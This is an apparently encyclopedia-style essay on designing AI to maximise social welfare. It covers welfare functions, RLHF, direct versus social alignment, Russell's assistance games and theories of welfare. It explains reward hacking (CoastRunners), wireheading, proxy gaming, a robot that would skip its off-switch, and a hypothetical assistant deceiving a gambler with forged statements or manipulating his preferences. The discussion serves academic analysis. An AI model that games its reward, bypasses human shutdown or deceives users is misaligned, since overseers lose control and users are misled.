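# Designing AI to maximise social welfare: utilitarian and welfarist approaches

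## What it means for an AI to maximise social welfare

Welfarist approaches to artificial intelligence hold that AI systems should make people's lives go as well as possible overall. The idea comes from moral philosophy, and its best-known form is utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill developed in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Economists later put it into mathematical form, and some AI researchers have since adopted it as a candidate objective for machines. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel of DeepMind describes a "broadly utilitarian" vision in which AI should, in the long run, create the greatest happiness for the largest number of people or sentient creatures. By contrast, a Kantian view holds that AI should follow only principles that we could rationally will to be universal law, and on other views the main task is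 to make AI do what people direct it to do.

A person's welfare, or well-being, is how well her life goes for her. Utility is a number that represents her welfare or, in much of economics, her preferences. Her preferences can conflict with her welfare. For example, a smoker may prefer to have a cigarette even though it shortens her life.

### Consequentialism, welfarism and the sum

Utilitarianism combines three claims, and a person can accept some of them without the rest. Consequentialism is the view that we should judge acts and policies by the value of their outcomes. It doesn't specify what makes an outcome valuable, so a consequentialist might care about the number of surviving plant species. Welfarism is the view that an outcome's value depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it. If each person fares as well in one outcome as in another, a welfarist ranks the two equally,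 even if someone broke a promise in only one of them. The third claim, the sum rule, is that we should rank outcomes by the total of everyone's welfare, counting each person equally.

Utilitarianism requires counting each person equally. *The History of Utilitarianism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that this separates utilitarians from egoists, who also judge acts by their consequences but consider only the consequences for themselves. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook on the theory, extends the requirement across nationality, gender, place, time and even species, and in principle it forbids people to favour their own families over distant strangers, though they may have good practical reasons to do so.

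Suppose a city with three residents can adopt plan A, which would leave them with welfare levels of 10, 10 and 1, or plan B, which would leave them with 6, 6 and 6. A utilitarian adds up the numbers and picks A, by 21 to 18. Someone who cares most about the worst-off resident picks B. A prioritarian, who holds that a given gain in welfare matters more the worse off its recipient is, may also pick B, depending on how much more it matters. All three are welfarists because they judge the plans only by the residents' welfare levels, so an argument against adding up welfare is not necessarily an argument against welfarism. Now suppose that plan A requires the city to seize the third resident's house without a hearing. Someone who would object to that whatever the welfare levels were rejects welfarism itself.

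Many philosophers, including Derek Parfit and Amartya Sen, define utilitarianism as this combination. Eyal (2014), in *Non-Consequentialist Utilitarianism*, disagrees. He points out that the classical utilitarians identified right conduct with promoting happiness but did not add that happiness is what makes an outcome good. He imagines a judge who must decide whether to punish an evil assassin who is now quadriplegic and whom the public believes innocent, so punishment would not protect, deter or console anyone. The judge believes the world would be more just, and therefore better, if the assassin suffered. But the judge sets her free out of compassion, because she holds that one should always maximise total utility (here, welfare). The judge is therefore a utilitarian, even though she knowingly chooses the outcome she considers worse.

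Eyal grants that such a judge may seem odd, and claims only that her position is consistent. The label hardly matters to a designer, since the judge and an orthodox utilitarian would want the same behaviour from a machine. His list of non-consequentialist justifications for maximising the sum of welfare is more useful. People may appeal to a hypothetical social contract, equal respect for persons, virtues such as compassion, or simply their agreement with the theory's verdicts in particular cases. A critic who refutes one of these justifications must still answer the others.

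### Kymlicka's two parts

In *Contemporary Political Philosophy*, the political philosopher Will Kymlicka (1990) divides utilitarianism more simply, into an account of human welfare and an instruction to maximise it, giving equal weight to each person's welfare. This division is more practical for designers because the account of welfare determines what a machine would have to measure, and the instruction determines what it would do with the measurements. Either part can be mistaken while the other is sound. Two designers who agree on the instruction may also build quite different systems if one takes welfare to be pleasure and the other takes it to be the satisfaction of preferences.

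Some utilitarians offer their theory as a guide to everything a person does. In his book on the main schools of political thought, Kymlicka concentrates on utilitarianism as a test for laws and institutions. He still discusses individual conduct, because much of the theory's political appeal rests on the belief that it is the only coherent and systematic moral philosophy, with one principle for both citizens and the state. The emphasis on institutions suits AI fairly well. A model that scores loan applications for a whole country is more like a law than a friend, and we expect legislators to calculate impartially even though we find that trait unattractive in friends.

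Kymlicka sees two attractions in utilitarianism. It needs no religious premise, because people suffer and flourish whether or not God exists or they have souls, and nearly everyone already cares about this in their own case. It also makes moral judgements depend on who is helped or harmed, so anyone who condemns gambling or homosexuality must identify a person whose life goes worse because of it or give up the condemnation. At its best, Kymlicka writes, utilitarianism is "a strong weapon against prejudice and superstition". The philosopher J. J. C. Smart, writing in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, likewise wanted an ethics free of theological associations. He did not try to prove utilitarianism, since he thought that a person's ultimate moral principles depend on attitudes or feelings. He hoped only to state it in a form that some people would find persuasive.

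Both attractions are reasons to judge by consequences for people's welfare, but neither is a reason to add that welfare up rather than combine it some other way. A prioritarian also needs no religious premise, and she asks just as insistently who is helped and who is harmed.

### The social welfare function

Economists write the general idea as a formula:

W = f(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

Here n is the number of individuals, u₁ is the utility of person 1 (a number for her welfare), u₂ that of person 2, and so on. The rule f turns all these numbers into a single score for society, W. Such a rule is a social welfare function. Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, gives the formula in this open form as the expression of welfarism in general. Classical utilitarianism is the special case in which f is addition:

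W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

To use the function, one works out the utility each person would have under each available choice, applies f to those utilities, and picks the choice with the highest W. The comparison of Plans A and B followed this procedure. Welfarism is restrictive because the u's are the only inputs, so the seizure of a house can lower W only by reducing someone's utility, for example through the owner's distress or the neighbours' fear. Ng deliberately leaves open, at this stage, whether the utilities represent preferences or happiness, and whether the individuals include animals.

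### Reward and learning

In reinforcement learning, a system is trained to maximise reward, a number such as the score in a video game. The system tries out actions, receives a reward signal from its environment, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over the long run. Gabriel, following the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, names four elements of such a system. The policy determines how the system behaves at a given time. The reward signal defines its goal. The value function estimates how much reward a situation will lead to in the long term, which matters because an action that brings immediate reward may lose more reward later. The model of the environment predicts how the world will respond to the system's actions.

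An AI's reward is whatever number its designers choose, and it has no connection with anybody's welfare unless they build one, so Sutton and Barto's comparison of reward to pleasure and pain in an animal can mislead. In these terms, an AI designed to maximise social welfare is one whose reward is meant to track W. Nobody can measure W directly, so designers would have to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it.

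For many tasks, such as answering medical questions, developers cannot write down a formula for the reward. They can instead train the system on human feedback, asking people to compare alternatives, typically two replies to the same request, and choose the better one. In the standard form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate model to predict these choices and use its predictions as the reward for the system being trained. This pushes the system towards outputs that people prefer when they compare them. But these people are judging replies rather than reporting how well their own lives go, and they may never meet the people whom the finished system affects.

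### Direct and social alignment

The alignment problem is how to make AI systems pursue the goals that we want them to pursue, but "we" is ambiguous. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) split the problem according to whose goals are at issue. A system is directly aligned when its goals are consistent with those of its operator, meaning whoever creates, runs and controls it, regardless of its effects on third parties. It is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, counting the welfare of everybody it affects. They find that other writers often blur the two. Paul Christiano's definition, on which an AI is aligned with an operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do", covers only direct alignment, and H may want something that harms many other people. Stuart Russell writes of machines whose objectives are imperfectly aligned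 with "our own" without specifying who "we" are.

Their main illustration is an invented one, told twice. Mark develops a recommendation model to maximise user engagement on a social network, and the model increases political polarisation. In one version Mark finds this out and carries on. Korinek and Balwit class that as a failure of social alignment: the model achieved the goal its operator gave it, and society bore the cost. In the other version Mark is dismayed. Now they class the case as a failure of direct alignment, because Mark does care about polarisation and gave the model a goal too narrow to include it. The software could be identical in both versions, and so could the harm. No inspection of the model alone would reveal which failure had occurred, since the only difference lies in what Mark wants. (By their definitions the dismayed Mark's model is socially misaligned as well,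 at least until he repairs it.)

A better specification of the goal would help the dismayed Mark but would do nothing about the indifferent one, who already has the system he wants. For the indifferent Mark, Korinek and Balwit look to outside pressure from social norms, laws, markets and the technical architecture within which systems operate.

Direct alignment is hard because an operator has to work out her goal, convey it to the system and get the system to act on it correctly, and any of these steps can go wrong. Mark's dismay came from a badly chosen goal. Another character, Tim, tells his phone to "call Jon" at eleven at night and wakes his boss instead of his brother, because the phone misinterpreted a goal that was clear to him. Ted removes race from the data for a system that screens job applicants, and the system reconstructs it from names, addresses and schools. All of these difficulties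 carry over to social alignment, but working out the goal becomes a different task because the goal no longer belongs to a single person. An order to "make us happy" is ambiguous even from one speaker, who might mean pleasure or satisfaction with life. When the order is given on behalf of a whole society, it is also unclear who "us" includes.

The gap between the two kinds of alignment consists of what economists call externalities. In Korinek and Balwit's usage, an AI system imposes an externality when it affects others without their agreement and without compensating them. Their examples include surveillance, the manipulation of consumers, and unfair discrimination by systems that assess applicants for jobs or loans. Another is AI that displaces workers and so depresses wages, which economists call a pecuniary externality because the harm arrives through a change in prices. Externalities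 can also be good. A tool for scientific discovery, for example, may benefit the public far more than it benefits its developer. Social alignment requires the system's goals to include harms and benefits to everyone as if they were the operator's own, which can still leave some harmful externalities in place. By that standard, a system that displaces some jobs while creating a great deal of value may well be worth having, while many forms of mass surveillance may not be worth having at all.

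Social alignment follows what a society wants, which may differ from what maximises welfare. Korinek and Balwit consider two corporations in fierce competition, each with its own AI system. A system that wins market share for one firm seriously damages the other, but they still count it as socially aligned, provided that the competition is lawful and benefits consumers, because society's norms permit it. A utilitarian would agree only if the gains to others outweighed the rival's losses. A society may want its members to be free to compete, or to have certain rights, even if that does not maximise total welfare.

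### Ideal social alignment

Korinek and Balwit describe a benchmark called ideal social alignment. They assume that society has complete and well-defined preferences over every choice the AI system might face. For any two options, society either prefers one or finds them equally good, and these rankings are consistent with each other. They also assume that society itself creates, operates and fully controls the system. Under these assumptions, the social alignment problem reduces to the direct one of aligning the system with its operator, because society is the operator. A social welfare function can then be applied, since it also requires a complete ranking of the options.

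In theory, a perfect altruist could stand in for society by running the system and carrying out society's preferences as if they were her own. But if she misjudged those preferences, or did not notice that they had changed, the supposed altruist would be a dictator. The authors regard this as a significant risk wherever no democratic process exists to correct her.

They do not expect anyone to reach the ideal. People disagree about outcomes even in a well-functioning democracy, and for practical purposes the authors rely on the rankings that nearly everyone accepts. They also caution that welfare functions, as economists commonly use them, may leave out duties and prohibitions that a society cares about. The function could include a penalty for violations, but it is hard to say how large the penalty should be, and a bad function does harm even when the people who impose it mean well.

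The benchmark gives the designer a finished ranking, but a real designer has to construct one. She must first decide what welfare is, because otherwise the u's in the formula are undefined. Then she needs a way to measure welfare and compare it between people before she can choose the rule f that combines their welfare. Even once she has W, there is still the question of whether a machine should maximise it or only take it into account within limits set on other grounds. Somebody must also decide whose welfare the function includes, such as that of a product's users, a country's citizens, or every being, living now or later, whose life can go well or badly.

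## Why the idea appeals to AI designers, and the first designs

Besides having the two attractions that Kymlicka describes, utilitarianism looks easy to program, which appeals to people who build AI systems. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls consequentialism "inherently algorithmic", and several designers have tried to turn some version of the theory into a working system.

### The structural argument

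The case for thinking that utilitarianism suits machines runs as follows.

1. Training pushes a reinforcement learner to choose the actions that maximise its expected total reward, where each possible future counts in proportion to its probability.
2. Act utilitarianism, which applies the utilitarian test to each act separately, requires an agent to choose the act that maximises expected total welfare.
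3. The two have the same structure, so a designer can turn a reinforcement learner into a utilitarian agent by making its reward equal to welfare.
4. Theories built on rights or on reasons have a different structure.
5. It is easier to align a system with a moral theory that shares its structure than with one that does not.

It follows that utilitarianism should be easier to encode than its rivals.

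The third premise needs some care. A reinforcement learner typically maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. This sum runs over moments, while the utilitarian sum runs over people. The designer has to put the sum over people inside each r, because nothing in the learning method will do it for her. The discount factor is also foreign to utilitarianism. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now, whereas a utilitarian counts a person's welfare equally whenever it occurs. A designer can repair both mismatches, so the premise survives.

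Gabriel says only that it "seems likely" to be easier to align AI with moral theories that share its structure. He uses this point against what he calls the simple thesis, that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like afterwards. If the method of building a system makes some values easier to build in than others, engineers who want to keep the choice of values open will have to design for that deliberately.

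Some of Gabriel's harder cases are more difficult than others. Some moral views require only that people have enough of certain goods. A maximiser does not naturally stop at enough, but researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, have proposed "quantilizers", which in effect treat a top tier of good actions as equally acceptable instead of searching for the single best one. Rights are harder to accommodate because they forbid certain acts however much total good they would do. Suppose a designer subtracts 1,000 from the reward whenever the system seizes someone's house. The system will still seize the house if doing so brings a gain of 1,001, so the right can be outweighed, which its defenders did not intend. She can instead impose the right as a constraint on the maximising, but Gabriel notes that the most promising methods of this kind require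 her to specify the constraint fully in advance, and even then the system tends to satisfy it only approximately.

Kantian and contractualist theories require an agent to understand what a reason is and to apply hypothetical tests to reasons. In 2020, Gabriel thought this was well beyond most existing systems. Language models can now discuss reasons in ordinary prose, which weakens that part of the argument. However, a model that discusses a principle fluently may still fail to act on it.

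*Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism*, an essay on Brian Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering, comes closest to claiming that if utilitarianism is easier to encode, that is a reason to adopt it.

 

That essay argues that the need to state ethics formally forces us to give up many of the intuitions that make a coherent ethics hard to build. It adds that when a machine has to apply a theory, we are less tempted to reject the theory for being uncomfortable to apply. The argument has some merit, because a theory that nobody can state precisely may contain an unnoticed contradiction, and trying to program it is one way to find out.

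But other goals can be stated just as precisely as the utilitarian one. A prioritarian can replace each u in the sum with its square root, so that gains to the badly off count for more, and a computer can maximise the result just as easily. It can also maximise the welfare of one dictator, or the number of minutes that users spend on a website, with the same ease. The form these goals share makes it convenient to maximise something, but designers need other grounds for choosing what to maximise.

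### Roff's objections

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, accepts the likeness between reinforcement learning and utilitarianism and treats it as a warning. She argues that reinforcement learning commits designers to a crude hedonistic act utilitarianism, with reward in place of pleasure. In her view, several problems that AI safety researchers present as new are old objections to utilitarianism.

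One problem is negative side effects. An objective that includes only one feature of the world treats everything else as worthless, and Roff compares the resulting damage to the utilitarian's difficulty in protecting rights while pursuing the greatest total welfare. Another is reward hacking, in which a system collects reward in a way its designer did not intend. Gabriel gives the example of an agent trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Roff is reminded of Bentham's remark that pushpin, a simple game, is worth as much as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. We call the boat's behaviour a hack because we had a further goal in mind, just as we blame a father who plays pushpin all day because we think he should be with his children.

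Roff's last parallel is wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal. The AI researchers Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau found that reinforcement learners would use a "delusion box" that let them alter their inputs before receiving them. Roff compares this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users the best possible feelings while they do nothing real.

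The parallels are good for hedonism and maximising, but they leave out impartiality. An agent that shuts itself in a delusion box resembles an egoist, whereas a hedonistic utilitarian would have to consider everyone else's pleasure first and might be obliged to stay outside and keep the machines running. Impartiality is also missing from Roff's example, in which a person jumps a queue because her time seems worth more and jumping will please her. An act utilitarian would also have to count the annoyance of everybody behind her.

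Roff anticipates the objection that the "utility" in a utility function is just a number, unrelated to the utility of moral philosophers. She replies that the two have the same content and a shared history, which runs from Bentham through John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on expected utility to the mathematics behind modern AI. That history may explain why people confuse the two, but it doesn't make them identical, since the points in CoastRunners are not anyone's welfare. It is easier to defend her more modest claim that choosing a reward is a moral choice, and that words such as "value" and "utility" can keep the people who make it from noticing this.

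She also doubts that designers can escape the choice by letting the system work out its objective from data. A system that discovers what someone values should not necessarily promote it. Her example is a misanthrope who secretly enjoys pinching people, whose AI should presumably not help him plan to do so. Giving the system several objectives does not settle the matter either, because it then needs a principled way to choose between them. Roff suggests adding constraints, or some notion of satiation, so that an agent can register that it has had enough reward.

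### Jeremy

The computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson applied the structural likeness literally. In 2004 they presented Jeremy, a program that gives advice by doing Bentham's "moral arithmetic". *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes how it works. The user enters each action under consideration and the name of each person it would affect. For each person, the user estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be on a five-step scale, which the program converts to numbers from 2 to −2. The user also estimates how likely that result is, which the program converts to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds the products for everyone affected and recommends the action with the highest total.

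Suppose some neighbours are deciding whether to hold a party in their street or in a park. Ana would love a street party, Ben would mildly enjoy either, and Carla, who works nights, may lose sleep if the party is outside her window.

| Person | Street | Park |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Ben | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Carla | −2 × 0.5 = −1.0 | 0 × 0.8 = 0 |
| **Total** | **1.1** | **1.3** |

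Jeremy recommends the park. If the user forgets to list Carla, the street wins by 2.1 to 1.3.

Accounts of the program differ on whether it also counts how long the pleasure lasts. The 2006 article mentions no such input, but *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) and *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) both describe it as multiplying intensity, duration and probability, as Bentham's theory would require. If Ana and Ben would enjoy themselves for four hours at either party, and Carla would lose only one hour of sleep, the street scores 6.4 + 2 − 1 = 7.4 and the park 3.2 + 2 = 5.2, so counting duration changes the recommendation from the park to the street.

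Jeremy's design therefore specified nearly everything in the social welfare function except its inputs. The program treats welfare as pleasure, adds it up and picks the option with the highest total. The user must supply the options, the people and all the estimates. Anderson and colleagues concluded that a machine could follow the theory at least as well as a person, since it would do the sums exactly, favour nobody and consider every action. They added that it would need the same data a person would need, and getting that data is almost all of the difficulty.

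They gave up the theory for a different reason, writing that most ethicists think it conflicts with intuition because it could permit killing one person to save five. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* adds the case of a group that enjoys humiliating one of its members. Jeremy's short scale makes this second case worse. The largest harm the program can record is −2 × 0.8 = −1.6, so three onlookers who are very likely to be mildly amused (3 × 0.8 = 2.4) outweigh any harm to the victim. A utilitarian could fix that with a longer scale, but enough onlookers would still outweigh the victim.

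The team named its next program, W.D., after the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) presents the program as the team's response to critics of act utilitarianism. Ross gave no procedure for settling conflicts between duties, so the team built another system, MedEthEx, that learned one from cases on which ethicists agreed. MedEthEx advises health workers whose patient has refused treatment. Each option gets separate scores for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. If a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic on long-standing religious grounds, the right answer is to accept his decision, although he will probably die. The program used four such cases to derive a principle that covered the other 14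 possible cases.

The principle could not be a weighted sum, because the team found that linear weights did not capture how the duties relate. So they had abandoned both the sum rule and the idea that only welfare matters, although two of their duties still concern good and harm. Their project website, Machine Ethics, lists work up to 2022 and still describes the method of drawing principles from agreed cases. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson doubted that anyone could guarantee ethical behaviour from deep learning systems, which learn opaquely from data that nobody has vetted.

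### Hibbard and the smiling faces

A machine that acts on its own cannot stop to ask a user for estimates of everybody's pleasure. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed that the machine detect people's happiness directly. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce a machine's behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it.

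This fills in the step that Jeremy left to the user, but gives less detail on how to combine the readings. Hibbard saw that a machine that maximised average happiness could raise the average by killing unhappy people. If three people score 8, 8 and 2, their average is 6, and without the third it is 8. In his slides for *What is This Thing Called Love?*, he therefore rejected a single value for average happiness and called for a machine that is like a mother who values every child. This comparison doesn't supply a replacement rule, since a mother with three children still has to decide what to do when their interests conflict. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, he expected machines to learn to handle such conflicts by simulating human social interactions in detail.

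Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected that the machine might learn the wrong thing. He told a possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks, but that learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones because of how the photographs were taken. He suggested that a superintelligent machine rewarded for smiles might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces.

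Hibbard (2006) replied that he had never proposed using neural networks like the army's. He also argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that such a recogniser would not mistake a molecular picture for a happy person.

Hibbard is right that the crude version of the error is avoidable, but a recogniser's accuracy on real human faces does not show how it would respond to objects unlike anything in its training. A powerful maximiser makes this worse because it searches for whatever scores highest, and so tends to find the cases where the recogniser is wrong. Even a perfect recogniser of human expressions would measure only a proxy for happiness, so a drug that made everyone smile would score highly whether or not it made them happy.

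Hibbard later changed his approach. *Model-Based Utility Functions* (2012) proposed that an agent should first infer a model of its environment and then calculate utility from that model instead of from its raw inputs, so that it would gain nothing by deceiving its own sensors. Training on human feedback descends from his original two-stage plan, although the reaction its first model learns to predict is a preference between replies.

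### Russell and the assistance game

Both earlier designs give the machine a fixed quantity to maximise. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that this is a mistake. He compares designers to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. Russell's alternative has three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour.

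The proposal grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell and Andrew Ng described in 2000. The method works out what reward would explain observed behaviour, instead of starting from a reward. On its own, this is not quite what a helpful machine needs, because a robot that watches a woman make coffee every morning should infer that she wants coffee without adopting the goal of getting coffee for itself.

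Russell and his colleagues therefore describe the situation as a game between two players, whom Russell calls Harriet and Robbie the robot.

1. Harriet has preferences, which guide what she does. Robbie begins with only a range of possibilities about them, each with a probability.
2. Both players receive the same payoff, which is how well the outcome satisfies Harriet's preferences.
3. Harriet acts, and Robbie revises its probabilities in the light of what she did.
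4. Robbie takes whichever action now has the highest expected payoff. The options can include asking her a question or doing nothing.

In one example, Harriet cares about paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ dollars to her and a staple 1 − θ, but Robbie, a robot, does not know θ. Harriet can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and Robbie can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If Harriet were alone, she would make two paperclips, worth $1.04 to her, rather than one of each, worth $1. But Robbie would take two paperclips as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 more, for a total of $47.84. If she makes one of each, Robbie infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51. She therefore makes one of each, partly to teach Robbie what she prefers, and a robot that assumed she was choosing as if she were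 alone would misjudge her preferences.

Uncertainty also gives Robbie a reason to let Harriet switch it off. Suppose Robbie could book her a hotel, and thinks the value of the booking to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and +60. Booking at once has an expected value of +10, and switching itself off has a value of 0. Robbie could instead propose the booking and wait. There is a 40% chance that Harriet dislikes the plan and switches Robbie off, which has a value of 0. There is a 60% chance that she lets it go ahead, which has an average value of +30. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = +18, so Robbie does best to leave the decision to her.

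This result depends on Harriet's judgement. If she makes the wrong choice with the same probability e whatever the plan is worth, the value of waiting falls to 18 − 26e. If she errs more than about 31% of the time, Robbie does better to book without asking. Robbie also has no reason to wait if it becomes certain what she wants. This is dangerous if it is wrong, which can happen if its initial range of possibilities leaves out her real preferences.

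Russell specified how a machine should treat its ignorance. He took welfare to be the satisfaction of preferences, a view with well-known difficulties, and left open how to infer the preferences of people who are often confused, impulsive or wrong about what their actions will lead to. Researchers have made progress on the computation. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build structures in the video game Minecraft without being told which structure they had in mind. The assistant reduced the number of actions participants needed, but it served one person at a time, and that person's goal affected nobody else.

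### Many people instead of one

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, observe that most technical discussion of alignment concerns one person and one machine. Russell does discuss cases involving more than one person. If a robot, Robbie, were loyal only to its owner, Harriet, it might delay a stranger's flight so that she could keep a dinner engagement. If Robbie instead weighed everyone's preferences equally, it might leave Harriet to cook her own dinner while it helped people in greater need elsewhere, and she might wonder why she bought it. Russell leans towards the utilitarian approach of adding up everyone's preferences with equal weight, partly because of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, but he would give no weight to sadists' preferences for other people's suffering.

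When Harriet was the only person in the game, she and Robbie had the same payoff, so she had no reason to mislead it. Adding other people can give her one. Suppose Robbie sets the temperature of a room that Harriet shares with Ivan. She likes 18 degrees, he likes 22, and Robbie chooses the average, 20. If Harriet behaves as though she likes 14 while Ivan behaves honestly, the average falls to 18, which is what she wanted. Robbie can no longer treat behaviour as reliable evidence of what people want, because each person gains by exaggerating.

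Robbie also has to decide how much one person's preference counts against another's. Harriet's choices show that she prefers 18 degrees to 22. If we multiplied all her utilities by ten, she would make the same choices, but her contribution to the total would be ten times as large. In the one-person game, this scale didn't affect which action was best.

Arnaud Fickinger, Russell and colleagues studied exaggeration in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020). In their game, several people first demonstrate their preferences by making choices, and the robot then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. People have to live with the choices they make in the demonstration, so to mislead the robot they must accept something they like less. Having to sit in the cold for an hour might deter Harriet from pretending to like 14 degrees, but probably not if that hour would set the temperature for the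 next ten years.

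## What counts as welfare: pleasure, preferences, informed preferences or interests

A social welfare function needs a number for each person's welfare, and philosophers disagree about what the number should measure. Kymlicka considers four answers: pleasure, valued experiences of any kind, satisfied preferences, and informed preferences. Other philosophers would add a list of things, such as health and friendship, that improve a life whether or not the person wants them.

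These answers can lead to different decisions when someone asks for a thing that may be bad for him. Suppose Leon is playing online roulette at one in the morning. He bets £10 on red about 60 times an hour, and since red covers 18 of the wheel's 37 numbers, he loses about £16 an hour on average. He enjoys it. But he has already lost most of this month's rent, he told his sister on Sunday that he wanted to stop, and he believes red is more likely on the next spin because black has come up seven times in a row. He now asks his AI assistant, whose only objective is his welfare, to send another £200 to the casino.

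### Pleasure

Hedonists hold that creatures are better off if and only if they receive a greater balance of pleasure over pain (Heathwood 2014, *Subjective theories of well-being*). They usually define both terms broadly, counting contentment as pleasure and anxiety as pain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does in its entry on hedonism.

A hedonistic assistant might well refuse to send the money, because it would count the dread Leon would feel about his landlord next week as well as his excitement tonight. But his losses would matter to it only through how they feel. If it could hide his bank statements and secretly arrange a loan, it would no longer count much of the harm. It could also build him a private casino, with invented opponents and winnings, which he would enjoy more than the real one.

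The standard objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine. *Thought experiment 8* (Edmonds, 2025) traces the machine to Nozick's 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Kymlicka argues that if pleasure were our greatest good, we would all volunteer to spend our lives attached to such a machine, but hardly anyone would. Roff compared wireheading to the experience machine.

Another objection concerns duration. Kraut (2024) discusses a puzzle from the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart about an oyster-like creature that feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure, but lives for an extremely long time. If a marvellous human life contains 1,000 units of pleasure a year for 90 years, and the oyster's contains one unit a year, the oyster's total overtakes the human's after 90,000 years. A hedonist who adds up pleasure over time has to say that the oyster then has the better life, and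 a machine that maximises pleasure might produce such lives if they required few resources.

Hedonists can reply that our reluctance to enter the machine is poor evidence against their view. We may distrust the technicians, worry about the people we would leave behind, or be attached to the lives we already have. Someone who learned that she had been in such a machine all along might hesitate to leave it. These points weaken the objection, but they don't do much to answer the case of Leon's private casino. Most people would think the assistant had wronged him even if the technology never failed and nobody else was affected.

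### Valued experiences

Some valuable experiences are not pleasant. Kymlicka gives the example of writing poetry, which a poet can find frustrating but well worth doing. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Derek Parfit mentions Sigmund Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to a confused euphoria. These examples suggest a broader account, on which a person's welfare is the extent to which she has the experiences she values, pleasant or not.

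An assistant with this objective would have to find out what Leon values about his nights at the roulette wheel. If he values the suspense and the company of other players, a poker league for matchsticks might serve him better than a transfer of £200. But Leon would also value the pride of having paid off his debts, and a forged bank statement would make him as proud as a real one if he never checked it.

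The experience machine is therefore relevant again. As Kraut describes it, the machine gives a detached brain any illusory experience the subject chooses, which could include a poet's struggle with a difficult line. Kymlicka concludes that we want more than the experiences. For example, a man who wants to be in love wants there to be someone he loves.

The philosopher L. W. Sumner would answer that a person's satisfaction with her life counts as welfare only if it is informed and autonomous. This excludes satisfaction based on the forged statement. It also concedes a lot, because two people with exactly the same experiences could then have different levels of welfare.

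### Satisfied preferences

On the preference account, one outcome is better for a person than another if and only if she prefers it. A utility function u represents her preferences if u(x) is greater than u(y) exactly when she prefers x to y. Her preference is satisfied when the world is the way she wants it to be, whatever she feels or believes about it. Many economists favour this account because it seems to let each person decide what is good for her. It is also attractive for AI design because people's choices leave a record.

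The view that welfare consists in satisfied preferences needs a restriction. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit knowing. If every satisfied preference counted, the recovery would have made Parfit's own life go better, which he finds implausible. He describes a narrower view, the Success Theory, which counts only preferences about one's own life.

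The simplest preference-satisfying assistant sends the £200 because Leon wants it to. But Leon also wants to pay his rent and to be someone who doesn't gamble. If the assistant adds up his satisfied desires, weighted by strength, then satisfying each urge to bet raises the total, and the assistant can raise it further by giving him more urges to satisfy.

In Parfit's counterexample to adding up in this way, he offers to inject you with an addictive drug that will make you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. He guarantees a free supply for life, but taking the drug gives no pleasure. The additive version implies that the drug makes your life go better, because your life then contains thousands of strong desires that are all satisfied, and hardly anyone would agree. Parfit's alternative is to count global preferences, which are about a whole life or a large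 part of it. Your preference for the life without the drug is global, and what Leon told his sister on Sunday looks like a global preference against the casino.

A machine could also raise satisfaction without giving anyone what they now want. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke observes that one can either change the facts to fit a person's preferences or change the preferences to fit the facts. She thinks changing the preferences sometimes seems right. Helping Leon lose his urge to gamble would be a plausible example. But it might be easier for an assistant that only maximised satisfaction to make him content with a bare room and a free game. Nobody could tell from his level of satisfaction alone whether the assistant had cured him or lowered his hopes.

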